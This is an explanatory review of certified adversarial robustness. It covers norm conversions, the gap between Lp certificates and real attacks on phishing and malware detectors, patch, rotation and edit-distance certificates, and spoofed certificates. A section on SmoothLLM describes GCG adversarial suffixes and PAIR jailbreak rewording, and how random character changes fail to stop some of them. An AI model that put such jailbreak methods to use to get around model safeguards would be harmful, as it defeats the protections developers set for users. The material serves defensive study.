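Hu and colleagues report ImageNet results at both radii because work on Lipschitz methods commonly uses 36/255 and work on smoothing commonly uses 1. On ImageNet, a radius of 36/255 allows every pixel value to change by only 0.09 of a level at once. LipNeXt's 41.2% certified accuracy at that radius therefore covers much fainter changes spread across the image than its CIFAR-10 figures do.

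Enlarging an image changes distances too. Copying each pixel of a 32 × 32 image into a 7 × 7 block produces a 224 × 224 image that looks the same, but it makes the L2 size of any change to the original seven times as large.

### Converting between norms

The L2 size of a change δ is the square root of the sum of d squares, one for each value. None of these squares can exceed the square of the largest change, ‖δ‖∞, so the sum is at most d times that square. Hence

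‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d·‖δ‖∞.

The L2 distance is largest at the corners of the L∞ ball, where every value changes by the same amount. For the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, a corner lies at an L2 distance of 55.4 × 8/255 = 1.74, about twelve times the certified radius of 0.141.

A random point in the same L∞ ball, not just a corner, typically lies at a distance of √(d/3) × 8/255, or 1.0, from the center, which is still seven times the certified radius. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) also notes that balls in different norms cover very different volumes in high dimensions.

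Cullen and colleagues prove the general result. Suppose a certificate covers an Lp radius r_p and the attacker's limit is an Lq radius r_q. The certificate leaves some of the attacker's options open whenever

r_q > min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r_p,

where 1/q or 1/p counts as zero for the L∞ norm. An L2 certificate of radius r therefore covers L∞ changes only up to r/√d. For 36/255 on CIFAR-10, that is the 0.65 of a level in the table above.

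An L∞ certificate of 8/255 covers L2 changes only up to 8/255, because a larger L2 change could fall entirely on one input value and exceed the L∞ limit. An L2 certificate covers every L1 change up to the same radius.

An L2 certificate with a radius of 1.74 would cover the whole L∞ ball of radius 8/255, but few images have one. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed network that Sun and colleagues trained with hard images discarded had only 29.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.5, and its certified accuracy at 1.74 cannot be higher. SortNet, which certifies in L∞ directly, reaches 40.4% at 8/255, so an L∞ certificate is better for someone worried about L∞ attacks.

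### A study that gives figures for both norms

Zhenpeng Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, acknowledges this mismatch and measures its effect. Li fine-tuned two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, to classify network connections as normal or as some type of attack. Each connection is a list of features, such as port numbers and packet sizes, written out as text. An attacker can directly set only 14 to 27 of these features, depending on the dataset, so the method adds noise to those features alone and certifies only changes to them.

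The threat model allows the attacker to change each of these features by up to 0.05, an L∞ limit. The certificates are in L2, and the study reports certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.05. By the conversion above, that radius covers L∞ changes of only 0.010 to 0.013, so the matching numbers could easily mislead a reader. Covering the full L∞ limit takes an L2 radius of 0.05 times the square root of the number of controllable features. Li reports certified accuracy at both radii.

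| Dataset and model | At L2 radius 0.05 | L2 radius that covers the L∞ limit | Certified accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 76.2% | 0.187 | 69.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 67.5% | 0.187 | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 81.7% | 0.250 | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 100.0% | 0.250 | 100.0% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | 75.6% | 0.260 | 65.5% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 69.0% | 0.260 | 64.9% |

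The figures in the right-hand column are the relevant ones for the security question, and they are up to 17 points lower than those at 0.05. The samples are small, with 120 to 168 connections per dataset. The RT-IoT2022 figures also depend on extra training with noise, since certified accuracy at the larger radius was below 4% under the default training.

The conversion factor is small here because there are few features to protect. It is 3.7 for 14 features, compared with 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Restricting the certificate to features an attacker can control also keeps the required radius small. If an attacker could alter all 82 features in HIKARI-2021, the required radius would be 0.45, about the largest that Li can certify with 200 noisy copies at the noise level used.

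The study is less clear about units. Li describes a feature's scale in terms of its range, but elsewhere says that the features are standardized. A change of 0.05 in a port number, which runs from 0 to 65,535, would be about 3,277 ports if the unit were the range, or 1,000 ports if it were a standard deviation of, say, 20,000.

### Everyday changes lie far outside the ball

*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports the average L2 distance between CIFAR-10 images and distorted copies of them, for fifteen kinds of distortion at five strengths. The table shows six of these distortions, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

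| Distortion | Mildest | Strongest | Mildest, as a multiple of 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 2.98 | 3 |
| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 2.38 | 11 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 12.95 | 16 |
| Contrast | 2.80 | 9.51 | 20 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 10.20 | 20 |
| Elastic distortion | 7.37 | 4.76 | 52 |

Even the smallest distortion, the mildest defocus blur, averages slightly more than 108/255 (0.42), the largest radius in LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results. The mildest brightness change is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about ten levels. Yet *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that such distortions leave the true label unchanged.

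L2 distance is also a poor measure of how badly a distortion affects an image. The average distance for elastic distortion falls as the distortion gets stronger. Fog and brightness changes have similar distances, but fog lowers a network's accuracy much more.

Moving the picture also produces large distances. If a white 16 × 16 square in a black 32 × 32 image shifts one pixel to the right, one column of 16 pixels turns black and another turns white. That changes 32 pixels, or 96 values, by the full range, so the L2 distance is √96 = 9.8, about 69 times the certified radius. Even if the square is only four levels brighter than its background, the distance is 4 × 9.8 = 39 levels, which is still more than the certified radius of 36. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same explanation for real photographs, where pixels change sharply along the edges of objects.

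Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated CIFAR-10 images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to 3 pixels to make a network misclassify them. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two of these images, a dog and a horse. Both were at least 15.83 from the originals in L2, where the largest possible distance is 55.43, and at least 0.87 in L∞.

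These two images are typical. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compares every CIFAR-10 test image with a scaled, rotated and shifted copy, and finds that no copy is within the usual Lp limits of its original. Certificates for such changes need a different kind of radius. *DeformRS* (2021), for example, states its certificates in degrees of rotation or pixels of shift.

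A network can still classify an image correctly when it lies outside the ball. In the study of common distortions, adversarial training with an L2 radius of 0.1 gave 83.4% accuracy on the distorted images, most of which were much further than 0.1 from the originals. Robustness to small changes can therefore carry over to much larger ones, but this accuracy was measured on particular distortions and comes with no proof.

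### Between the test images

A new photograph will almost certainly lie outside every test image's certified ball. Even a slightly brightened copy of a test image is, on average, 16 times the certified radius from the original. The test certificates therefore don't cover a new photograph, which needs its own certificate. Certified accuracy only estimates how often the certifier will succeed on new images of the same kind.

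The same certified radius can cover much or little of the space between images, depending on the data. Cullen and colleagues note that a ball of radius 2 might contain all the other samples in one dataset and none in another. A larger radius isn't always desirable, because a large enough ball contains images with a different true label.

Local robustness concerns one input x, while global robustness concerns all pairs of inputs. A classifier is globally robust at ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same class or abstains on at least one. It needs the option to abstain because a picture of a cat can be turned into a picture of a dog in steps smaller than ε, and a globally robust classifier that always had to answer would have to give the same class at every step.

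A Lipschitz network becomes globally robust if it abstains whenever an input's certified radius is below ε. When it answers, the predicted class is constant within ε of the input, so every input in that range gets the same class or an abstention. This holds even for untested inputs, because the Lipschitz constant applies everywhere. But a network that always abstained would also satisfy the definition, so the share of inputs that get an answer has to be measured on test data. Under this rule at ε = 36/255, the largest LipNeXt network would answer correctly on 81.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images and would abstain or be wrong on the rest.

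## Do certificates cover the attacks that real adversaries use?

Certificates mostly do not cover the attacks that real adversaries use. Documented attackers rarely keep their changes within a small Lp ball. They crop a picture, cover part of it, redraw a logo or build a new input from scratch, and a certificate for a small Lp ball applies to none of these. Researchers have built certificates for some of these changes, but each holds only under its own assumptions about the attacker.

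### Why researchers chose Lp balls

Lp balls are convenient for testing because nobody has to relabel the images. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after every pixel has changed by one or two levels, so researchers can test a network on any number of altered copies and know the right answer for each. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) report in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who introduced this way of measuring robustness, meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 paper.

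These limits are also mathematically convenient, because one norm and one number define them completely. To stay within an L∞ limit, a gradient attack only needs to clip each value after each step. If a pixel started at 120 and the limit is 8 levels, a step to 131 becomes 128. Under L2, the attack shrinks the whole change by one factor. Proofs are equally easy to start, because an L∞ ball is a lower and an upper limit for every input value, which is what interval bound propagation starts from.

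Cullen and colleagues add that the Lp model suits many kinds of system and roughly matches what people and machines can perceive. They treat the size of the Lp ball as a fair proxy for the effort an attack takes and how easily someone could detect it. This proxy is useful only if the attacker cares about being detected in this way.

### Who has to make small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for a real product or service to illustrate each case.

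| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact likeness to a given input | None found |
| The content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An unsuspicious appearance | A disguise that fools face recognition while guards are watching |
| A working payload | Email spam, malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

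The first row is the closest match to a small Lp ball. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attacker often gains from being subtle, for example by avoiding detection for longer. But an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can make a visible one, or start from a different input. In the boxing match example, the limit on changes is loose because the viewers want the attacker to succeed and will tolerate cropping or a wide border. Pirates have even filmed a television screen.

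Papers on adversarial examples are often motivated by an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either attack requires no knowledge of machine learning and works against every classifier. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

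An even simpler attack is to submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the network gets one wrong. Many defences, including certified ones, make this easier because they raise the error rate on such inputs. An attacker free to choose the image would need fewer than two tries on average against the LipNeXt network trained for radius 1 on ImageNet.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence of the time for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The defence was an adversarially trained network that nobody had broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3, despite many attempts. When the researchers changed only the background, leaving the digit and a margin around it untouched, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. This attack didn't require access to the network's weights, and it found an error after a median of six tries.

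The paper includes a dissent by Goodfellow, one of its authors. His coauthors argued that a network with mistakes in a larger volume of its input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow answered that volume is usually irrelevant, because an attacker can rely on a method that computes one particular altered image for each input, even though those images cover no volume. Security depends on whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and whether different models share them. Small-change errors have all of these properties, so giving up some ordinary accuracy to remove them can be worthwhile, depending on how often attackers are present. In one of the paper's comparisons, a robust network was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers using the stated method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

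### How attackers evade deployed classifiers

Later evidence mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient calculations. This is weak evidence by itself, since a successful evasion may leave no record. So they also obtained data from a security company's working detector of phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a small subset of the others used tricks known for decades.

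Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-place teams needed 320 and 608 queries, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Even so, the researchers say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

A phishing page has to fool a person as well as a detector. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested this on 470 people, half of whom judged ordinary phishing pages and half of whom judged pages that had evaded a detector. Three of the four alterations made in the laboratory left the pages about as convincing as ordinary phishing. The fourth, added typos, made them less convincing. People noticed typos more often than a replaced background, although replacing the background changes far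 more pixels. The study also included real pages that had got past a commercial detector, such as pages with blurred logos or patterned backgrounds. People spotted these more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so their makers had evidently not kept the changes as faint as possible.

The largest study of this kind is *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, by Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025). They ran research detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages. These detectors compare a page's logo or overall appearance with those of known brands. Ji and colleagues then inspected 1,000 missed pages for each of four logo-based detectors.

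| Detector | Visibly different logo or page | Part of these with merely an outdated logo | Logo close to the genuine one |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 55.5% | 15.4% | 44.5% |
| Phishpedia | 73.6% | 19.4% | 26.4% |
| PhishZoo | 35.1% | 0.8% | 64.9% |
| Involution | 76.0% | 10.2% | 24.0% |

Visible differences included missing logos, new colours, added text and pop-up windows. An outdated logo may not be an evasion attempt. The last column is an upper limit on subtle attacks, and probably a generous one. In some of that column's cases, the detector looked for the logo in the wrong part of the page. In others, the similarity score fell just short of the threshold. Ji and colleagues think this could be a sign of deliberate tuning, but they did not establish that it was.

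They also compared visible and subtle changes on pages with a slightly misspelled web address. Phishpedia caught 67.7% of these pages when the logo was genuine. Three standard gradient attacks on the logo lowered the figure only to about 60%, and the best subtle attack lowered it to 52.7%. Visible changes lowered it much further, so an attacker would have had little reason to compute a gradient. Putting the brand name in a different letter case reduced the figure to 35.6%, and removing the logo reduced it to 11.4%.

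*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about machine-learning models that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a model's gradients, and its operators don't intend it to answer outsiders' queries. Its features also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The paper argues that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are the more practical threat, and that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit.

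The best counterexample comes from Gmail, where Google uses a model called Magika to identify each attachment's file type and send it to the right malware detector. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), researchers changed just 13 bytes of a malware file and made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases. Against an improved version, which Google has since put into use, a well-equipped attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Small changes suit this attacker because the file must still run. These attacks came from researchers, but according to the paper, a criminal could search by trial and error without computing gradients. This fits Goodfellow's dissent, since the errors were easy to find and worth exploiting. However, an L2 or L∞ radius would be the wrong measure here, because the natural limit is on the number of bytes changed,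 and each changed byte can take any value.

### How Lp-trained networks handle other attacks

How much robustness carries over from Lp training to attacks that no certificate covers varies widely with the attack.

Rotation and translation are among the worst cases. Engstrom and colleagues tried a grid of rotations and shifts on each CIFAR-10 image and counted the image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all of them. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from about 93% to 8%, and that of a network adversarially trained in L∞ fell from about 80% to 6%, so the training didn't help here. Cullen and colleagues warn that Lp certificates are unlikely to cover geometric attacks.

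Researchers have studied attacks that use physical objects more than most other threats. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested a network that recognised ten people's faces. The attacker could put any pattern on glasses frames covering 6.5% of the image. The best network with L∞ adversarial training was less than 40% accurate under strong attacks, and the training had already lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about 20 points. Randomized smoothing did worse, with accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak attacks and often close to zero under strong ones.

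These failures do not contradict the smoothing proof. Changing 6.5% of the values in a 224 × 224 image by half their range gives an L2 distance of about 49. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies and a σ of at most 1. With those settings and a 0.1% chance of error, even a unanimous vote would certify a radius of only about 2.5.

Their second test put adversarial stickers on 40 stop signs, and here smoothing did help. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed network was slightly more than 60% accurate under strong attacks, while the best adversarially trained network stayed below 50% and most of the others barely improved on an ordinary network. The smoothed network's accuracy was still nearly 40 points lower than on unaltered signs. Wu and colleagues simulated the glasses and stickers on digital images, which makes the attack somewhat stronger than a real one, because a printed pattern also has to work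 when photographed and seen from different viewpoints.

The same networks were much more robust to the Lp attacks they had trained on, so poor training does not explain these results. When Wu and colleagues instead trained networks on images with an adversarial rectangle pasted in, the networks became highly robust to both glasses and stickers. Like glasses and stickers, the rectangle completely replaces one part of the image, though it does not closely resemble either.

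Small changes can also work outside the computer. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested imperceptible changes both physically and digitally. ResNet20 withstood every physical attack in the first round. The researchers then tried adversarial images made to fool other models on each network. Every network, including ResNet20, failed against at least one of these. An Lp certificate would have been useful here because the changes were small and the first round had made ResNet20 look more robust than it was.

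Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built attacks that search for the most harmful version of a weather effect or other distortion. Their adversarial snow had lighter flakes than ordinary simulated snow but caused more errors, because the attack chose the flakes' brightness and direction. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on fog, snow, JPEG artefacts, elastic warping, a striped texture called Gabor noise and L1 changes. None of the networks below had trained on these attacks. A score of 100 means that a network does as well against an attack as the best networks trained on that attack.

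| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ attacks | Average score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2,400 levels | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Lp training tripled the score against unforeseen attacks and lowered clean accuracy by three points. Pushing L∞ training further raised the L∞ score but lowered the score against unforeseen attacks, so a network that is more robust to L∞ attacks can be less robust to unforeseen ones. L2 training did best, but at a radius of 2,400 pixel levels, or 9.4 with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which is more than nine times the radius of 1 at which researchers usually certify ImageNet networks. One of the six attacks is an Lp attack, which probably inflates these averages a little.

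The previous section described a success on common distortions. Wu and colleagues cite another, from 2019 work in which Lp training made malware classifiers robust to evasions that attackers could really carry out.

### Certificates for patches, rotations and edits

Defenders of certification can point out that it isn't limited to Lp balls, since researchers have built certificates for several sets of changes that are closer to real attacks.

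*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defense that relies on a patch covering only part of the image. The network classifies the image many times, each time seeing only a narrow band of it, and the class with the most votes wins. Suppose the image is 32 pixels wide, each band is 4 pixels wide and the patch is 5 pixels wide. With one band starting at each column and wrapping around the edge, there are 32 bands, and the patch can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them. Moving 8 votes from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by 16, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe, whatever the patch shows. On CIFAR-10, the method reached about 57.6% certified accuracy against a 5 × 5 patch anywhere in the image, with 83.8% clean accuracy.

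This proof assumes a single patch of known maximum size. Two separate stickers could touch twice as many bands, and a glasses frame spanning a face would touch most of them.

Rotation certificates apply smoothing to the angle instead of the pixels. The classifier rotates the image by many random angles and takes a vote, and the certified radius is in degrees. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10° and the winning class has probability 0.9, the formula from the first section gives a radius of 10° × 1.28 = 12.8°. *DeformRS*, mentioned in the previous section, reached 39% certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 10° in either direction.

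A rotation certificate covers only rotations. It does not cover a rotation combined with faint noise, even if each would be harmless alone. A proof that adds angles together also has to account for how image files are rotated. Each new pixel value is calculated from neighbouring old ones, so a rotation of 5° followed by one of 3° produces a slightly different file from a single rotation of 8°.

For programs and text, the natural measure is edit distance, the number of single characters or bytes inserted, deleted or replaced. *RS-Del* (Huang et al., 2023) smooths a classifier by having it vote on many copies of the input, each with bytes deleted at random. If each byte is deleted with probability 99.5% and the attacker has edited 128 bytes, all the edited bytes disappear from 0.995¹²⁸, or about 53%, of the copies. Those copies look just as they would have without the attack, so the attacker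 can influence only the other 47%. A class that had at least 97.4% of the votes before the attack therefore keeps a majority. On the malware detector MalConv, this approach gave 91% certified accuracy at an edit distance of 128 bytes.

This is the closest match between a certificate and an attack on a deployed system. The Gmail researchers changed 13 bytes, or 50 against the improved version, both well below 128, although the certificate is for a different model. But the proof again assumes a limit that a determined attacker may not respect. Gilmer and colleagues point out that sophisticated malware already encrypts its contents and varies the code that decrypts them. Two copies of the same virus can then differ in far more than 128 bytes.

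### SmoothLLM's guarantee for language models

Language models are the hardest case, because no simple distance measures how much a text's meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can change nearly every character and preserve it. The attacker also usually has no original prompt to stay close to. In a jailbreak, for example, the attacker can use any wording that makes a model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse.

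*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) describes SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) as the first defence to offer a formal certificate against jailbreaks. SmoothLLM addresses prompts in which a forbidden request is followed by an adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search. Such suffixes are often nonsensical and tend to stop working when a few characters change. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then checks whether most of the answers are jailbroken and returns one that agrees with the majority.

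The guarantee depends on an assumption called k-instability: the suffix fails whenever at least k of its characters have changed. The rest is counting. Suppose the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes M characters. The number X that fall in the suffix follows the same law as drawing M balls without replacement from an urn of m balls, of which m_S are marked:

P(X = i) = C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M),

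where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each copy then defeats the attack with probability at least α = P(X ≥ k). The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies do, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra give the example of a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix. If SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters, it changes 24, about 10 of them in the suffix on average. The probability that at least 6 are in the suffix is 97.8%. If 6 changes are always enough to disable the suffix, the attack has about a 2 in 100 million chance of succeeding when SmoothLLM uses ten copies.

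That tiny number is only as good as the assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested it on two small open models from 2023, Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters. They used two attacks. GCG searches for a suffix with the help of gradients, and PAIR has a language model reword the request until it works. As more characters changed, the attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted this curve to the share of attacks that still worked after k changes:

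success rate = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The last term means that about 1.3% of attempts still work however many characters change, so no value of k makes the original assumption true on this curve.

### A certificate fitted to measured attacks

The 2025 revision replaces "always fails" with "usually fails". A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if a copy with at least k changed suffix characters still produces a jailbreak with probability at most ε. The bound for each copy becomes

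α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(X ≥ k),

and setting ε = 0 recovers the original certificate.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts an ε of 0.05. The fitted curve drops below 5% at k = 6. With the same prompt lengths as before, α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend ten copies, but three would be enough. The formula gives a 98.6% chance of success with three copies, and with ten the chance of failure is about 2 in 100,000.

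However, the calculation treats ε as a property of each suffix, while the curve describes the average over many prompts. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive every random change and the other 95% survive none. The average success rate per copy is still 5%. But when an attack uses one of the surviving suffixes, all ten copies produce a jailbreak, and running a hundred copies would not help. The defence then fails against about 5% of attacks instead of 0.002%. The average alone cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

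There is some reason to worry about prompts that still work after small changes. PAIR's prompts work through their meaning, so a few misspelled words weaken them less than they weaken a GCG suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher value. They conclude that defending against PAIR takes a larger k, more copies or a larger ε.

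The numbers also depend on how SmoothLLM changes the text. One version replaces a continuous block of characters instead of scattered ones. The fitted curve for that version levels off at 4.3% and does not drop below 5% until k = 28. In a 240-character prompt, a 10% block contains only 24 characters, so no certificate with ε = 0.05 is possible at those settings.

Randomized smoothing for images also relies on measurement, but the certifier generates the noise it samples for the input being certified, and the formula then covers the worst-case attack within the ball. SmoothLLM's revised certificate instead takes its value of ε from attacks that researchers have already run. Future attackers may behave differently, and can look for prompts that still work after random changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt to the random copies within a single run, and they acknowledge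 that adaptive attacks built with a stand-in for the defence are possible in theory.

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish reactive defences, which respond to existing attacks, from proactive ones, which have to withstand attacks that someone designs after seeing the defence. Certificates for Lp balls, patches and edit distances are proactive within their limits, because they cover every change of the stated size. The revised SmoothLLM certificate is reactive. Its formula is a valid theorem, and its premise fits the data much better than the old one did, so it can help an organisation choose how many characters to change and how many copies to run. But the resulting security figure is a forecast about attacks like those in the sample. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that the curve has to be refitted for each model and attack, so a new kind of jailbreak can invalidate the guarantee even though the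 proof is correct.

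## Does a certificate show that the prediction is right or the input untouched?

A certificate shows neither. It proves that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball, and the proof is just as valid if that answer is wrong or an attacker made the input at the centre.

### Stable but wrong

A certificate proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the ball, without reference to the true label. A network can therefore give the same wrong answer throughout the ball, and this often happens even when nobody is attacking. When Cohen and colleagues classified ImageNet images by a vote of 100 noisy copies, the smoothed classifier was right on 65%, wrong on 23% and abstained on the rest. A vote of 100,000 copies gave the same wrong classes, so the errors were not due to bad luck in the sampling. Any class that clearly wins the vote, right or wrong, keeps winning within some radius, though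 that radius may be very small.

Researchers have also deliberately produced stable errors. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) started from ordinary adversarial examples and built connected regions of inputs around them. They proved that the network's wrong answer stays the same throughout each region, under changes in pixel intensity and geometric transformations.

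This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because the researchers know the true labels. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), for example, defines an image's robustness radius as the size of the smallest change that makes the prediction differ from the true label, so a misclassified image has a radius of zero. Certified accuracy likewise counts only predictions that are both correct and certified. In everyday use, a certifier has no labels, so it certifies right and wrong predictions alike.

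Certified accuracy does not determine what share of the certified answers are right, which someone relying on a deployed network would want to know. The largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 makes correct, certified predictions on 817 of every 1,000 images at radius 36/255, and wrong predictions on 73. If all 73 wrong predictions were also certified, 8% of the certified answers would be wrong. On ImageNet at radius 1, the corresponding numbers are 224 and 590, so between zero and 72% of the certified answers could be wrong.

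The true share is probably much closer to zero, because errors tend to lie near a decision boundary. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) ran certifiers without labels on small networks that recognise ten kinds of traffic sign. Requiring a certificate with a modest radius removed about 75% of the wrong predictions and only 11% of the right ones. In their numerical example, right answers fell from 90% of all images to 80%, and wrong ones from 8% to 2%, so the share of remaining answers that were right rose from 92% to 98%. A certificate is therefore useful evidence, though not proof, that a prediction on an ordinary input is correct.

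This evidence becomes unreliable for inputs unlike the training data. The linear classifier from the first section, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, has an L2 radius of 1.6 at the point (3, 1). At (300, 100) the score is 1,295 and the radius is 259, although the training data may contain nothing like that point. ReLU networks behave the same way far from the origin, and Franco and colleagues prove that any input far enough from the training data gets a valid certificate. Real images can't be arbitrarily far away, because their pixel values are limited, but in the researchers' experiments certification was worse than standard methods at detecting images from outside the training distribution.

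### What a certificate proves about a received input

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues give a theorem that a certificate carries no information about whether anyone has attacked the input. Their example is a constant classifier, like the one in the second section, which can certify every input, clean or attacked, at any radius.

A certificate doesn't show that the input is untouched, even for a useful classifier. The certifier computes its result from the network and the input it receives, without access to the input's history. If a camera and an attacker produce the same file, both copies get the same certificate.

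The theorem is right about what a certificate proves, but "no information" is too strong as a statistical claim. An attacker who makes the smallest change that works ends up just across a decision boundary, where the certified radius is close to zero. A very small radius is therefore a weak warning sign, because many unaltered images also have small radii and an attacker can aim for a larger one.

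A certificate does show that a small enough attack did not change the prediction. Suppose the network receives z and its prediction is certified at radius ε. If the original input x was within ε of z, the network must give both the same class. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022) proves this for classifiers that abstain where they are not robust. If the change to the input was of a permitted kind, any answer such a classifier gives matches the one for the original.

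This makes certificates more useful in deployment than certified accuracy suggests. Suppose the LipNeXt network follows the abstention rule from the third section at 36/255, and an attacker can change each image by at most that much. On the 927 images in every 1,000 that the network classifies correctly, the attacker may be able to force an abstention but can't cause a wrong answer. On 686 of them, the attacker can't force an abstention either, because those images have a radius of at least 72/255 and a Lipschitz certificate's radius shrinks by no more than the distance the input moves.

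All of this depends on the original being within ε of z. The certificate does not prove that it was, and nobody who receives only z can check.

### The first spoofed certificates

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed that an attacker can alter an image so that the classifier gives it the wrong class and issues a certificate for that class, often with a large radius. The spoofed certificate is still true, because the prediction is constant within that radius of the altered image.

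The certified radii set a minimum size for the attacker's change. Suppose the original image has a certified radius r for the right class and the altered image has a certified radius s for a wrong class. The balls of these radii around the two images can't overlap, since an input in both would have two predicted classes. The distance between the images must therefore exceed r + s. An attacker who wants a larger certified radius for the wrong class has to make a larger change and still hide it.

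The Shadow Attack, by Ghiasi and colleagues, sets no fixed limit on the size of the change but penalises features that make it look unnatural, such as abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, a strong shift in the image's overall colour, and different changes to a pixel's red, green and blue values. The result looks like a soft shadow across the picture. To spoof a smoothed classifier, the attack adds the same change to 400 noisy copies of the image and adjusts it over 300 steps to make the classifier assign the copies to the same wrong class.

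On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on every image where the classifier did not abstain. A restricted version that could only lighten or darken pixels succeeded 98.5% of the time. The table compares the average certified radii.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Spoofed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
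| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, a user who trusted predictions with larger radii would on average have trusted the spoofed images more than the genuine ones. This was barely true on ImageNet at the lowest noise level and false at the other two. To save computation, the researchers tried only ten target classes on ImageNet, so a more thorough attack might have done better.

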